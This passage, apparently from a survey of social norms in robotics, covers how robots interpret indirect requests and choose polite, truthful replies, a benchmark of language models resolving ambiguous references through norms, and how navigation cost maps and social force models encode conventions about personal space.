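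Politeness may not explain these results. Participants gave direct commands a median rating of 10 out of 10 for appropriateness, with no significant difference between the restaurant and tower tasks. They seem to have used the usual restaurant phrases out of habit, not because they thought a command would be rude. Williams and colleagues also concede that people might have avoided indirect requests if told at the start that the robot understood only commands. Seven participants, all of whom had used the literal robot, said they would be more direct next time.

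The paper warns that a robot without this ability could misunderstand 46% of what people say to it, the average share of indirect utterances per person. It compares this with a word error rate of 6.9% in speech recognition, which many researchers still consider too high. The two rates are not directly comparable because one is per utterance and the other is per word. If word errors occurred at random, a seven-word sentence would contain at least one about 39% of the time, so the two problems are closer in size than they look. The 2017 and 2018 papers also share some of their data, so the 2018 results do not confirm the earlier ones fully independently.

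In Coelho et al. (2026), native German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a person or a robot arm that supposedly understood speech. They used direct commands and conventional indirect requests more often with the robot. With a person, they asked for information more often and softened their language in subtler ways. This helps designers, because conventional phrases are the easiest to cover with rules.

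### One sentence from a superior and a subordinate

DIARC's pragmatics component contains such rules. Williams, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, write them in the form

u ∧ c →[α, β] i,

which means that utterance u in context c expresses intention i. The belief interval [α, β] shows how well the evidence supports the rule.

In one demonstration, a man called Jim tells a PR2 robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit." Under the rules, this is an order to bring the kit if Jim thinks the robot is his subordinate. If he thinks he is the robot's subordinate, it is a question about where the kit is, presumably so that he can fetch it himself. The interpretation depends on what Jim believes about their ranks, even if he is wrong, because his intention depends on those beliefs.

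When the robot has heard the sentence clearly, the program produces these intervals:

| Whom Jim thinks is the subordinate | He wants the robot to bring the kit | He wants to know where the kit is | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | [0.88, 0.95] | [0.05, 0.12] | Fetches the kit |
| Jim | [0.05, 0.12] | [0.88, 0.95] | Tells him it is in the break room |
| The robot can't tell | [0.47, 0.67] | [0.33, 0.54] | Asks which he wants |

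DIARC therefore uses rank to help infer what Jim wants and, under its rules for accepting commands, to determine whether his wish creates an obligation.

To apply a rule, the program multiplies the beliefs involved. In the first row, the belief that Jim said the sentence is 0.95, the belief that he considers the robot his subordinate is 0.8, and the belief in the rule is 0.8. Their product is about 0.61, and the plausibility of 0.9 comes from the rule. The program combines this result with those of other rules about the same intention.

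The printed formulas do not explain how the belief rises from 0.61 to the reported 0.88. The only other rule about fetching that applies to this sentence counts against it, so combining the two should not increase the belief. The robot would still prefer the right interpretation in the first two rows, but the exact intervals need checking before anyone relies on them.

The program combines every applicable rule, whereas defeasible logic would let a specific rule override a general one. Combining rules lets the program use several weak clues together, but a general rule about statements could also weaken the effect of a specific one about commanders and medical kits.

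### When should the robot ask?

The program first reduces the interval to a single number, p = β / (1 + β − α), and then calculates

λ = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The value of λ is 0 when p is 0.5, so the evidence favours neither side, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. The robot asks a question when λ is below 0.1, which happens when p is between about 0.32 and 0.68.

| Interval | Width | p | λ | Does the robot ask? |
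|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.88, 0.95] | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.49 | No |
| [0.62, 0.96] | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.14 | No |
| [0.50, 0.62] | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.01 | Yes |
| [0.31, 0.81] | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.005 | Yes |

A question is more likely when the interval is wide or close to 0.5. For example, [0.50, 0.62] is narrow but still leads to a question because the evidence is almost evenly split.

The robot applies this test first to Jim's words and then to his intention. If it is unsure what he said, it asks him to confirm the sentence. If it heard him well enough but can't tell what he wants, it asks whether he wants the kit or its location.

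Small differences between numbers set by hand can determine whether the robot asks for confirmation. Suppose the robot hears only moderately well. If Jim answers that he would like to know where to find a kit, the robot's belief interval for that intention is [0.52, 1], and it asks him to confirm. If he says "Bring him one", the interval is [0.55, 1], and the robot goes to get the kit. The intervals differ because the designers gave the two rules values of 0.85 and 0.9, respectively.

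The test also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Fetching a kit that nobody wanted wastes a little time, while wrongly assuming that Jim will fetch it could leave an injured commander waiting. A robot in a search-and-rescue team should probably use a different threshold for each error. Williams and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, not an evaluation, and the example uses only eight rules.

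### Running the rules backwards

The same rules can generate requests. The program starts with what the robot wants to communicate and looks for an utterance from which a listener with the same rules would infer it. Suppose the robot wants Jim to bring the kit and has a belief of 0.8 that he is its subordinate. Three of the eight rules lead to this intention:

| Possible utterance | Belief that it conveys the request |
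|---|---|
| "I want you to bring Commander Z a medical kit" | 0.95 |
| "Bring Commander Z a medical kit" | 0.90 |
| "Commander Z needs a medical kit" | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

The program then runs each candidate forwards through the rules to find what else it would imply, and lowers the candidate's score if the robot does not believe the implication. This prevents the robot from accidentally suggesting something false. If no candidate has an unwanted implication, the program can choose the one with the highest belief, "I want you to bring Commander Z a medical kit".

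That sentence is clear but not very polite. Williams and colleagues give a demand beginning "I want to know" as an example of rude speech. The intervals measure how reliably a listener will understand an utterance, so politeness affects the choice only if the designer builds it into the rules.

For more complex messages, the program repeats the process on parts of the sentence. To ask whether Jim wants the kit or its location, it chooses an either-or question and then finds a phrasing for each option. A later component, which turns the formulas into English, adds the polite "would you like" to the robot's question.

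### Learning what people mean

Wen and colleagues collected data to replace the hand-written intervals. First, 163 people online read sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?" and wrote down what the speaker might mean. Then 37 people on a college campus judged possible meanings of five sentences while imagining that they were in a restaurant or at a friend's house, and that they were or were not working as a waiter.

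The researchers used the same learning method as in the library and boardroom experiments. They grouped the answers by place, by role and by both, and also pooled them all, so the program could learn general rules as well as specific ones. Each combination of place and role had only 17 to 20 sets of answers, which is little evidence for the most specific rules.

### Choosing a reply

"Can you get me a coffee?" is both a question and a request, and the robot can respond to either or both. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz list four goals for the reply: correctness, informativeness, brevity and politeness.

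"Okay" is a brief reply to an indirect request, but earlier studies found that people prefer replies that address both the literal question and the request, such as "Yes. Here you go." If a busy robot says "Yes. Sorry, I am busy", it seems to accept the request and then refuse it, whereas "Yes, but I am busy" makes clear that the "yes" only answered the question. If someone asks "Would you mind getting off my foot?", the robot should simply move.

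To handle indirect requests, Briggs and Scheutz store both the literal and the intended meaning in each rule, along with a number for how much the utterance threatens someone's "face", or public image. Their Nao robot answers "Can you stop?" with "Yes" and then stops. For "Would you mind...?", the designer enters the intended meaning as the literal meaning too, so the robot does not answer the literal question.

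This robot always deals with the literal meaning first. Gervits, Briggs and Scheutz (2017), in *The Pragmatic Parliament*, propose a more flexible method for the directives that a robot gives, in which a voting algorithm combines the rankings of several goals. A simple points system shows how voting could work for replies too. Suppose the robot is able to get coffee but has a more urgent task, and each goal gives two points to the best reply and one to the second best:

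| Reply | Correctness | Informativeness | Brevity | Politeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "Certainly, right away." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Yes, but I have to finish something urgent first." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The honest explanation scores highest. But if the designer triples the points for politeness, the false promise wins by 8 points to 7. A robot that should never lie therefore needs truth as a hard constraint, so that the vote only chooses among true replies.

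### Should a robot soften its speech?

Scheutz and colleagues argue that a robot has no face of its own to protect, so it can admit a mistake, say that it did not understand or refuse a request without making excuses. Excuses would only distract the listener from the reason. They add that if a manufacturer had its robot hide errors to protect the company's reputation, people would still blame the robot and might wrongly blame other people as well.

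This is a good argument against robots making excuses for themselves, but much politeness protects the listener. Scheutz and colleagues accept that robots should avoid being very blunt with people. A robot that tells a nurse "You gave me the wrong order" in front of a patient may embarrass her even if it is correct.

A robot can often soften its wording without changing the content. "I'm afraid I can't open that cabinet" is as informative as "I can't open that cabinet". But "Perhaps later" is misleading if the robot will never have permission to open it. Indirect wording can also hide how urgent a request is. During a fire, "Would you mind leaving the building?" makes staying sound optional.

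### Which mug?

Norms can also help a robot work out which object someone means. Suppose a kitchen has one clean mug and two with leftover coffee, and someone says, "Can you pass me a mug?" If they are about to have a drink, they probably mean the clean one, but if they are washing up, they probably mean a dirty one. Norms about what people do with mugs help identify the speaker's intention here, whereas Jackson and Williams's robot used norms to rule out objects it was not allowed to fetch.

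Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether language models can use social norms to work out which object an ambiguous request refers to. They wrote 120 short scenes, each with an ambiguous request and five to seven objects, and asked 210 people which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then generated 9,000 scenes from these by varying details such as the objects and settings. The resulting dataset, SNIC, covers seven norms, such as serving with clean items, and two conflicts, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first.

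The researchers gave 12 models a description of each scene. In a second condition, they added a version in formal logic, and in a third, they also added a list of the norms.

| Model | Description | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
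| Average of all 12 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The formal version made little difference on average, so unclear descriptions were probably not the main problem. The list of norms greatly helped most models. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lacked knowledge of implicit norms but could follow explicitly stated norms.

The scores should be read with some caution because people did not agree strongly on the answers either. Even in the 51 scenes the researchers kept, participants chose only the expected object in half of their responses and chose it along with others in another third. Many of the scenes may be ambiguous, and it would be sensible for a robot to ask "Which one?", but the test did not allow the models to ask.

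GPT-4.1's near-perfect score also depends on having the right norms. The researchers gave it the same norms they had used to build the scenes, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to find out which norms apply. The newer planners in Zhao and colleagues' study also did better when told the norm but still often broke it, perhaps because they had to interpret images and carry out a whole plan instead of choosing one object from a written list.

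### What language models change

Language models make it less useful to write a separate rule for every polite phrase. Eight rules cover very few of the ways people make requests, and context can change what each phrase means. In *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues study utterances whose main meaning switches between direct and indirect when the situation changes slightly. A model trained on large amounts of dialogue can interpret phrases and situations that no designer listed.

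The SNIC results still support writing down the norms. A short list raised the average score by about 27 percentage points, and the people who run a kitchen could read and correct it. They would also have to supply facts a general model can't have, such as who owns the blue mug or who can give the robot orders.

Explicit rules with intervals also give the robot a clear test for when to ask for clarification. A language model could generate the possible meanings of Jim's sentence, and a separate program could compare them using facts about rank and the current task. If the robot did not know whether Jim considered himself its superior, both meanings would remain plausible and it would ask him.

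## Social conventions as costs and constraints in robot navigation

A robot asked to bring someone a coffee has to cross the room without cutting into a queue or driving between two people who are talking. Conventions about movement are often matters of degree, such as how much room to leave or how long a detour to accept. Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, quotes Rachel Kirby and colleagues as saying that social conventions are "tendencies, rather than strict rules". Robot designers therefore often represent such a convention as a number added to the cost of a path.

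### The cheapest path through a grid

Lu worked on the navigation software of the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of programs that runs on dozens of robots. The software divides the floor into a grid, called a cost map, and assigns each cell a cost for driving through it. The value 254 marks an obstacle, and 253 marks cells so close to one that the robot would hit it. Both values are "lethal", meaning that no path may include these cells. Around them, the cost falls exponentially with distance, so the robot tends to keep away from walls.

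A planner can then find a path with Dijkstra's algorithm:

1. It gives the robot's own cell a total of 0.
2. It takes the cell with the lowest total that it has not yet processed, and adds the cost of each neighbouring cell to that total.
3. If the sum is lower than the neighbour's recorded total, it records the new total and the cell it came from.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the goal, then follows the records back to the start.

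This produces the lowest-cost path on the grid. A second planner uses a smaller map of the robot's immediate surroundings to turn the path into motor commands. It generates a set of short movements and picks the one with the best score for progress towards the goal, closeness to the path and alignment. It repeats this until the robot arrives.

The search is fast because the grid is small for a planning problem. A floor of 20 by 20 metres with 5-centimetre cells has 160,000 cells, and doubling the area only slightly more than doubles the work. Adding a convention changes the values in the cells without adding any cells, whereas every new norm in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner multiplied the number of states.

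### From a convention to a number

Camara, in *A kinematic model generates non circular human proxemics zones*, gives a person's "personal zone" a radius of 1.2 metres and writes that people generally reserve it for friends and acquaintances. A cost map usually represents this space as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cost:

c(x, y) = A exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²).

Here x is the distance in front of or behind the person, y is the distance to the side, A is the peak cost, and σₓ and σᵧ set the width. To make the space larger in front, a designer can use a bigger σₓ for points ahead of the person. Suppose A is 100, σₓ is 1.2 metres in front and 0.6 behind, and σᵧ is 0.6. A cell 1.2 metres directly in front of the person then has a cost of 61, and one 1.2 metres directly behind has a cost of 14.

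Navigation software can represent a conversation as a strip of extra cost between two people who face each other, and the convention of keeping right as a fixed cost for every cell in the left half of a corridor. Which half is the left depends on the robot's direction of travel, so the software has to reassign that cost for each trip or include the robot's heading in the search.

Researchers often set these costs by guesswork. Union College's *Proxemics with humans* describes a robotics project whose members chose the costs of four zones around a person from their own observations. Lu found little or no discussion of how such values were chosen in earlier papers.

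A fixed shape for proxemic zones may also be wrong. Camara and Fox (2025), in *Modelling Proxemic Zone Shapes from Analytic and Simulated Motion Strategies*, derive the zones from how two agents move and find that their size and shape change with the properties of the other agent. Their model also covers the stopping distances that learner drivers memorise. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that doubles its speed needs four times the distance to brake. People may therefore reasonably want more space around a faster robot.

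### COMPANION

Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009), in *COMPANION*, put several conventions into one search. The name stands for "Constraint-Optimizing Method for Person-Acceptable NavigatION". Kirby developed the framework further in a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Social Robot Navigation* (2010). Its main components are:

| Component | What it does to a path |
|---|---|
| Distance | Makes longer paths more expensive |
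| Obstacles | Keeps the path clear of walls and furniture |
| Personal space | Makes it expensive to pass close to people |
| Keeping to one side | Favours the right side of a hallway |
| Escorting | Keeps the robot beside the person it accompanies |

The planner searches for the path with the lowest weighted sum of costs, so it trades off all the factors that matter for the route against each other. The conventions also apply to the whole route, so the robot can move to the right well before it meets someone, whereas a program that only avoids collisions might swerve at the last moment.

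Kirby tested the framework in simulation in many situations and showed that the robot's behaviour changed with different weights or with constraints for another culture's conventions. When escorting someone, the simulated robot sped up or slowed down at corners to stay alongside. At narrow points it left the side-by-side formation and returned to it afterwards. These simulations show that the weights produce the intended paths, but not whether people would like those paths.

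In a user study, people who passed a robot called Grace in a hallway interpreted its behaviour according to human social norms and attributed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. *Modeling human-like robot personalities* (2021) reports a similar result. Its robot used an "extrovert", an "introvert" or a non-social setting, which differed in speed and distance from people, and 19 of 20 participants noticed a difference. People evidently notice such differences in speed and distance, but they can perceive a robot as introverted without judging that it has kept a norm.

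Because people move, a planner must search repeatedly. Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009), in *Variable Sized Grid Cells for Rapid Replanning in Dynamic Environments*, speed this up by using small cells near the robot and larger ones further away. Using 5-centimetre cells in a 4-by-4-metre square around the robot and 50-centimetre cells elsewhere would reduce the 160,000-cell floor to about 7,900 cells. The robot loses little precision because it will search distant areas with small cells as it approaches them. In simulation, the method ran in real time and produced paths comparable to those from a full-resolution search.

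### Layers in common robot software

ROS originally kept most of its information in a single grid. Lu, Hershberger and Smart (2014), in *Layered costmaps for context-sensitive navigation*, write that this worked well for short, collision-free paths but could work poorly around people, once the values stood for more than "occupied" and "free". If a cell has the value 60, for example, the grid does not record whether the 60 came from a wall or from a person who has since walked away, so the software cannot determine whether to erase it.

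A layered costmap gives each kind of information its own layer. Lu's slides *Navigation Illumination* (2014) list layers for the fixed map, obstacles, the safety margin around obstacles, and people's personal space, as well as a "claustrophobic" layer. The software updates the map in two passes. It first checks each layer for the area that has changed, and then each layer writes its costs into that area of the combined map.

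The designer has to decide how to combine the layers. If two people each add 60 to the same cell, taking the higher value gives 60 and adding them gives 120, so only adding makes passing between two people worse than passing one. Either way, the planner receives what ROS's documentation (2017) calls "one score". But the layers still exist separately, so a program could compare their values along a rejected path and explain that the robot took a longer route to avoid a conversation.

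The ready-made social layers in the package *social_navigation_layers* are no longer current. ROS Index dates the latest version to August 2018 and lists none for "rolling", the distribution that receives ongoing development.

### Through the conversation or around it

Suppose two nurses are talking in a hospital lobby. The robot can drive 10 metres straight to its goal, including 2 metres between the nurses, or take a 16-metre route around the nurses. Ordinary travel costs 1 per metre, and driving between the nurses costs an extra w per metre.

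| w | Through: 10 + 2w | Around: 16 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | Through |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | Through |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | Either |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | Around |

The choice flips at w = 3, where two metres of interruption add as much cost as six metres of detour. This threshold depends on the other costs. If half of the longer route runs along the wrong side of a corridor, and the designer adds a cost of 0.5 per metre for that, the route's total cost rises to 20 and the choice flips at w = 5. The corridor rule therefore also changes how the robot treats conversations. A robot with a weight of 4, which used to go around the nurses, now drives between them.

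A planner that minimises a weighted sum of objectives can never choose some reasonable compromises. Suppose the robot has three routes: 10 metres with a discomfort of 10, 16 metres with a discomfort of 6, and 20 metres with none. If the weight on discomfort is below 1, the first route has the lowest sum. If it is above 1, the third does. The second route never has the lowest sum, although neither of the others is both shorter and more comfortable. Nicolescu and Feil-Seifer work with a planner that transforms the objectives to remove this limitation. They have extended it from a hallway scenario with two objectives to several scenarios with more than two objectives.

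### Why a wider personal space may not help

The weights also determine whether a robot avoids someone standing directly in its path. Suppose the robot can move only along the rows and columns of the grid. Ordinary travel costs P per metre, and the person adds a circular Gaussian cost with peak A and width σ. To pass at a distance d, the robot moves d to the side, drives past and moves d back. Compared with an empty floor, this costs

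2Pd + Aσ√(2π) exp(−d²/2σ²).

The first term is the cost of the detour, and the second is the cost of driving through the person's space. If P/A is greater than √(π/(2e)), or about 0.76, any sideways movement increases the total cost. Between 0.57 and 0.76, a wide detour is better than a slightly narrower one but still worse than going straight. Below 0.57, the robot goes around the person. Lu analyses the same two ratios.

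The width σ does not appear in either ratio, so widening people's personal space won't stop a robot from driving straight at them, but raising the peak enough will. When the ratio drops below 0.57, the preferred distance jumps from zero to about 1.6σ, or nearly a metre if σ is 0.6 m. In practice the person's body is a lethal obstacle, so a robot with a ratio above 0.57 would brush past people instead of driving into them.

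Even well-chosen paths may have little effect on people. Lu had participants and a robot travel along an office corridor 17 metres long and about 1.5 metres wide. The altered costs changed the robot's path, and the robot also used its gaze. Lu measured how fast participants walked but writes that the changes did not affect the interaction as significantly as he had expected. In the thesis's abstract, however, he reports that altered cost maps had a significant effect in user studies, provided that designers tune them carefully.

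### The freezing robot

A designer who never wants the robot to interrupt a conversation can make the strip between the nurses lethal. The robot then takes the 16-metre route at any weight. But if a bed blocks that route, the robot has no path left and stands still until the nurses finish or someone moves the bed. With a soft cost, it would have driven between the nurses.

A robot may stop because its planner treats every path as blocked, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Trautman discusses it in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology. Even one person can cause it. If someone stands in the middle of a 3-metre corridor and the robot may not come within 1.2 metres of them, only 0.3 metres remain on each side. Prediction can make the problem worse. A pedestrian walking at 1.34 metres per second could be anywhere within 6.7 metres after five seconds, so a planner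 that avoids every place the pedestrian might be will soon treat the whole corridor as blocked. People get through crowded corridors because others make way for them, but such a planner doesn't account for this.

Camara describes a proposal that penalizes entry into a person's personal zone. When a robot and a person both try to go first, the robot still avoids collisions but occasionally causes mild discomfort. A robot that always gave way might never get across a busy corridor.

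According to Kirsch, Khambhaita and Alami, a robot that uses soft costs may also appear confused when it follows the lowest-cost path among unpredictably moving people. This is presumably because that path keeps changing. With "directional" costs, the robot instead tries to resolve a conflict by changing its speed while keeping to its path. Many people would also slow down to let someone cross.

The designer can assign a very high soft cost to a convention that the robot may break only as a last resort. The highest non-lethal value in a ROS cost map is 252. If the strip between the nurses is 40 cells deep at that value and an ordinary cell costs 1, the robot will take a detour of up to about 500 metres to avoid the strip, but can still cross it if no detour exists. A washroom where cameras are forbidden should keep its lethal cost, since a blocked corridor does not justify filming people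 there.

### Forces instead of routes

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, represent the same conventions without a grid or a planned path. They describe a pedestrian's acceleration as a sum:

acceleration = (desired velocity − actual velocity)/τ + repulsion from people and walls + attraction + random fluctuations.

The first term moves the pedestrian towards the goal at their preferred speed, which averages 1.34 metres per second. Here τ is 0.5 seconds, and smaller values make the simulated pedestrians more aggressive. The "forces" represent the pedestrian's own motivation, not physical pushing. Repulsion from another person falls exponentially with distance, and people outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much. The repulsion around a moving person is elliptical, which leaves room for their next step.

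In simulations, pedestrians walking in opposite directions formed lanes, about four on a walkway 10 metres wide, although the model contains no rule about lanes. At a narrow door, the two groups took turns passing through in bursts. Both patterns occur in real crowds. A cost map would have needed a penalty for walking in the wrong lane, but in this model, lanes form because pedestrians avoid one another. The lanes are a regularity in behaviour, and whether they are also a norm depends on whether people demand that others keep to them.

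The social force model does not compute a total cost for comparing routes. With Helbing and Molnár's values, a person standing still repels others with 7 exp(−r/0.3) metres per second squared at a distance of r metres. A pedestrian who walks straight at them and stops is still driven towards the goal with 1.34/0.5 = 2.68 metres per second squared. The repulsion cancels this drive at about 0.29 metres, so the pedestrian would stay there until a random fluctuation moved them to one side. A grid planner would have found a way around before setting off. Cost maps seem better suited to choosing a route, while forces seem better suited to predicting how people will move.

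### Why, for whom and until when

A cost map does not record the reason for a cost. A cell might have a cost of 60 because the floor is wet, because a patient is undressing nearby or because two people are talking. The right response depends on the reason, since the robot could apologise to the talkers but should probably wait for the patient. A cell may also have a cost of zero only because nobody has considered it, so a zero cost does not imply permission.

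The map also doesn't represent who must follow a norm or whom it protects. A nurse may walk up to a patient's bed when a delivery robot may not, but each cell holds a single number, regardless of whose software reads it. A separate map for each role would solve this if the robot knew the roles.

Rules that depend on time are harder to add. A student project at Oregon State University aims to let a family mark rooms as private, for example a child's room from 1 to 3 p.m. If a robot plans a five-minute route at 12:58, the map still shows the room as free, so the path may go through it and the robot may arrive after 1:00. To avoid this, the planner would have to predict when the robot will reach each cell.

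Norms that depend on past events need more than one map. For "knock before you enter", the office should be impassable until the robot knocks and free afterwards. A planner could use two copies of the floor, joined at the places where the robot can knock. This is the combination of map and automaton used with linear temporal logic. But each additional norm of this kind multiplies the number of cells, so the search loses the speed that made cost maps attractive. Signal temporal logic, which measures the margin by which a robot keeps a norm, could supply limits on distance or noise during particular hours, but the planner would also have to keep track of time.

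Some norms are not about location at all. No cost on a floor plan can oblige a robot to say "excuse me".

### Costs that change with the situation

A program that recognises places can switch cost layers on and off, for instance by adding a cost for driving fast in a library. Other systems learn the costs. *Learning Social Cost Functions* (2024) starts from the example of a queue, where people may be standing still but the robot should not cut in front of them. The method learns one extra cost for what people are doing, and the existing planner handles everything else. This preserves reliable obstacle avoidance, but the learned cost is again an implicit norm that nobody can read.

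Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead trained a simulated robot's whole behaviour, rewarding it for passing people on the right and penalising it for passing on the left, according to Robohub's *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*. Moving such a robot to a country where people keep left would presumably require new training, whereas a designer using COMPANION could change one constraint.

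A robot could also send a camera image to a vision-language model, ask which convention applies and set its weights accordingly. A path search would then apply whatever costs it received, whereas the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested often broke a norm even when the prompt stated it. Choosing the convention remains difficult, because the small model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this purpose missed the right norm in about a third of scenes. In those cases, a path search would apply the wrong costs.

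### Do comfort scores measure norms?

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis and colleagues, 2023) states that "social" navigation still lacks a precise definition. It proposes eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and appropriateness to the context. It also gives guidelines for experiments, metrics, scenarios, benchmarks, datasets and simulators, and proposes a common software interface so researchers can compare results.

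Comfort is only one of the eight, but it is the easiest to turn into a number, such as the time a robot spends within 1.2 metres of anyone. That number can disagree with the norm in both directions:

| What the robot does | Time within 1.2 m of a person | Has it kept the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts through a 3-metre gap in a queue and takes the place in front | None | No |
| Rides in a full lift for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
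| Never leaves its charger | None | Yes, but it does no work |

A planner that already minimises a cost for personal space will be favoured by any score based on the same distances. Asking people whether they felt comfortable avoids this circularity, but their answers may not show whether the robot followed social conventions. Someone at the back of a queue may feel comfortable because they did not see the robot cut in, and someone afraid of robots may be uncomfortable with one that does everything right.

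*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) examined 85 papers for the metrics they used, the algorithms they compared, whether they surveyed people and how they reached their conclusions. To measure norm compliance, researchers would have to ask people in surveys whether the robot should have done what it did, as well as how they felt about it. Sarathy and colleagues' questions about what is allowed in a library or a boardroom could serve as a model, with short videos of robots in place of photographs. Researchers could then check whether the paths people call forbidden also have the highest costs.
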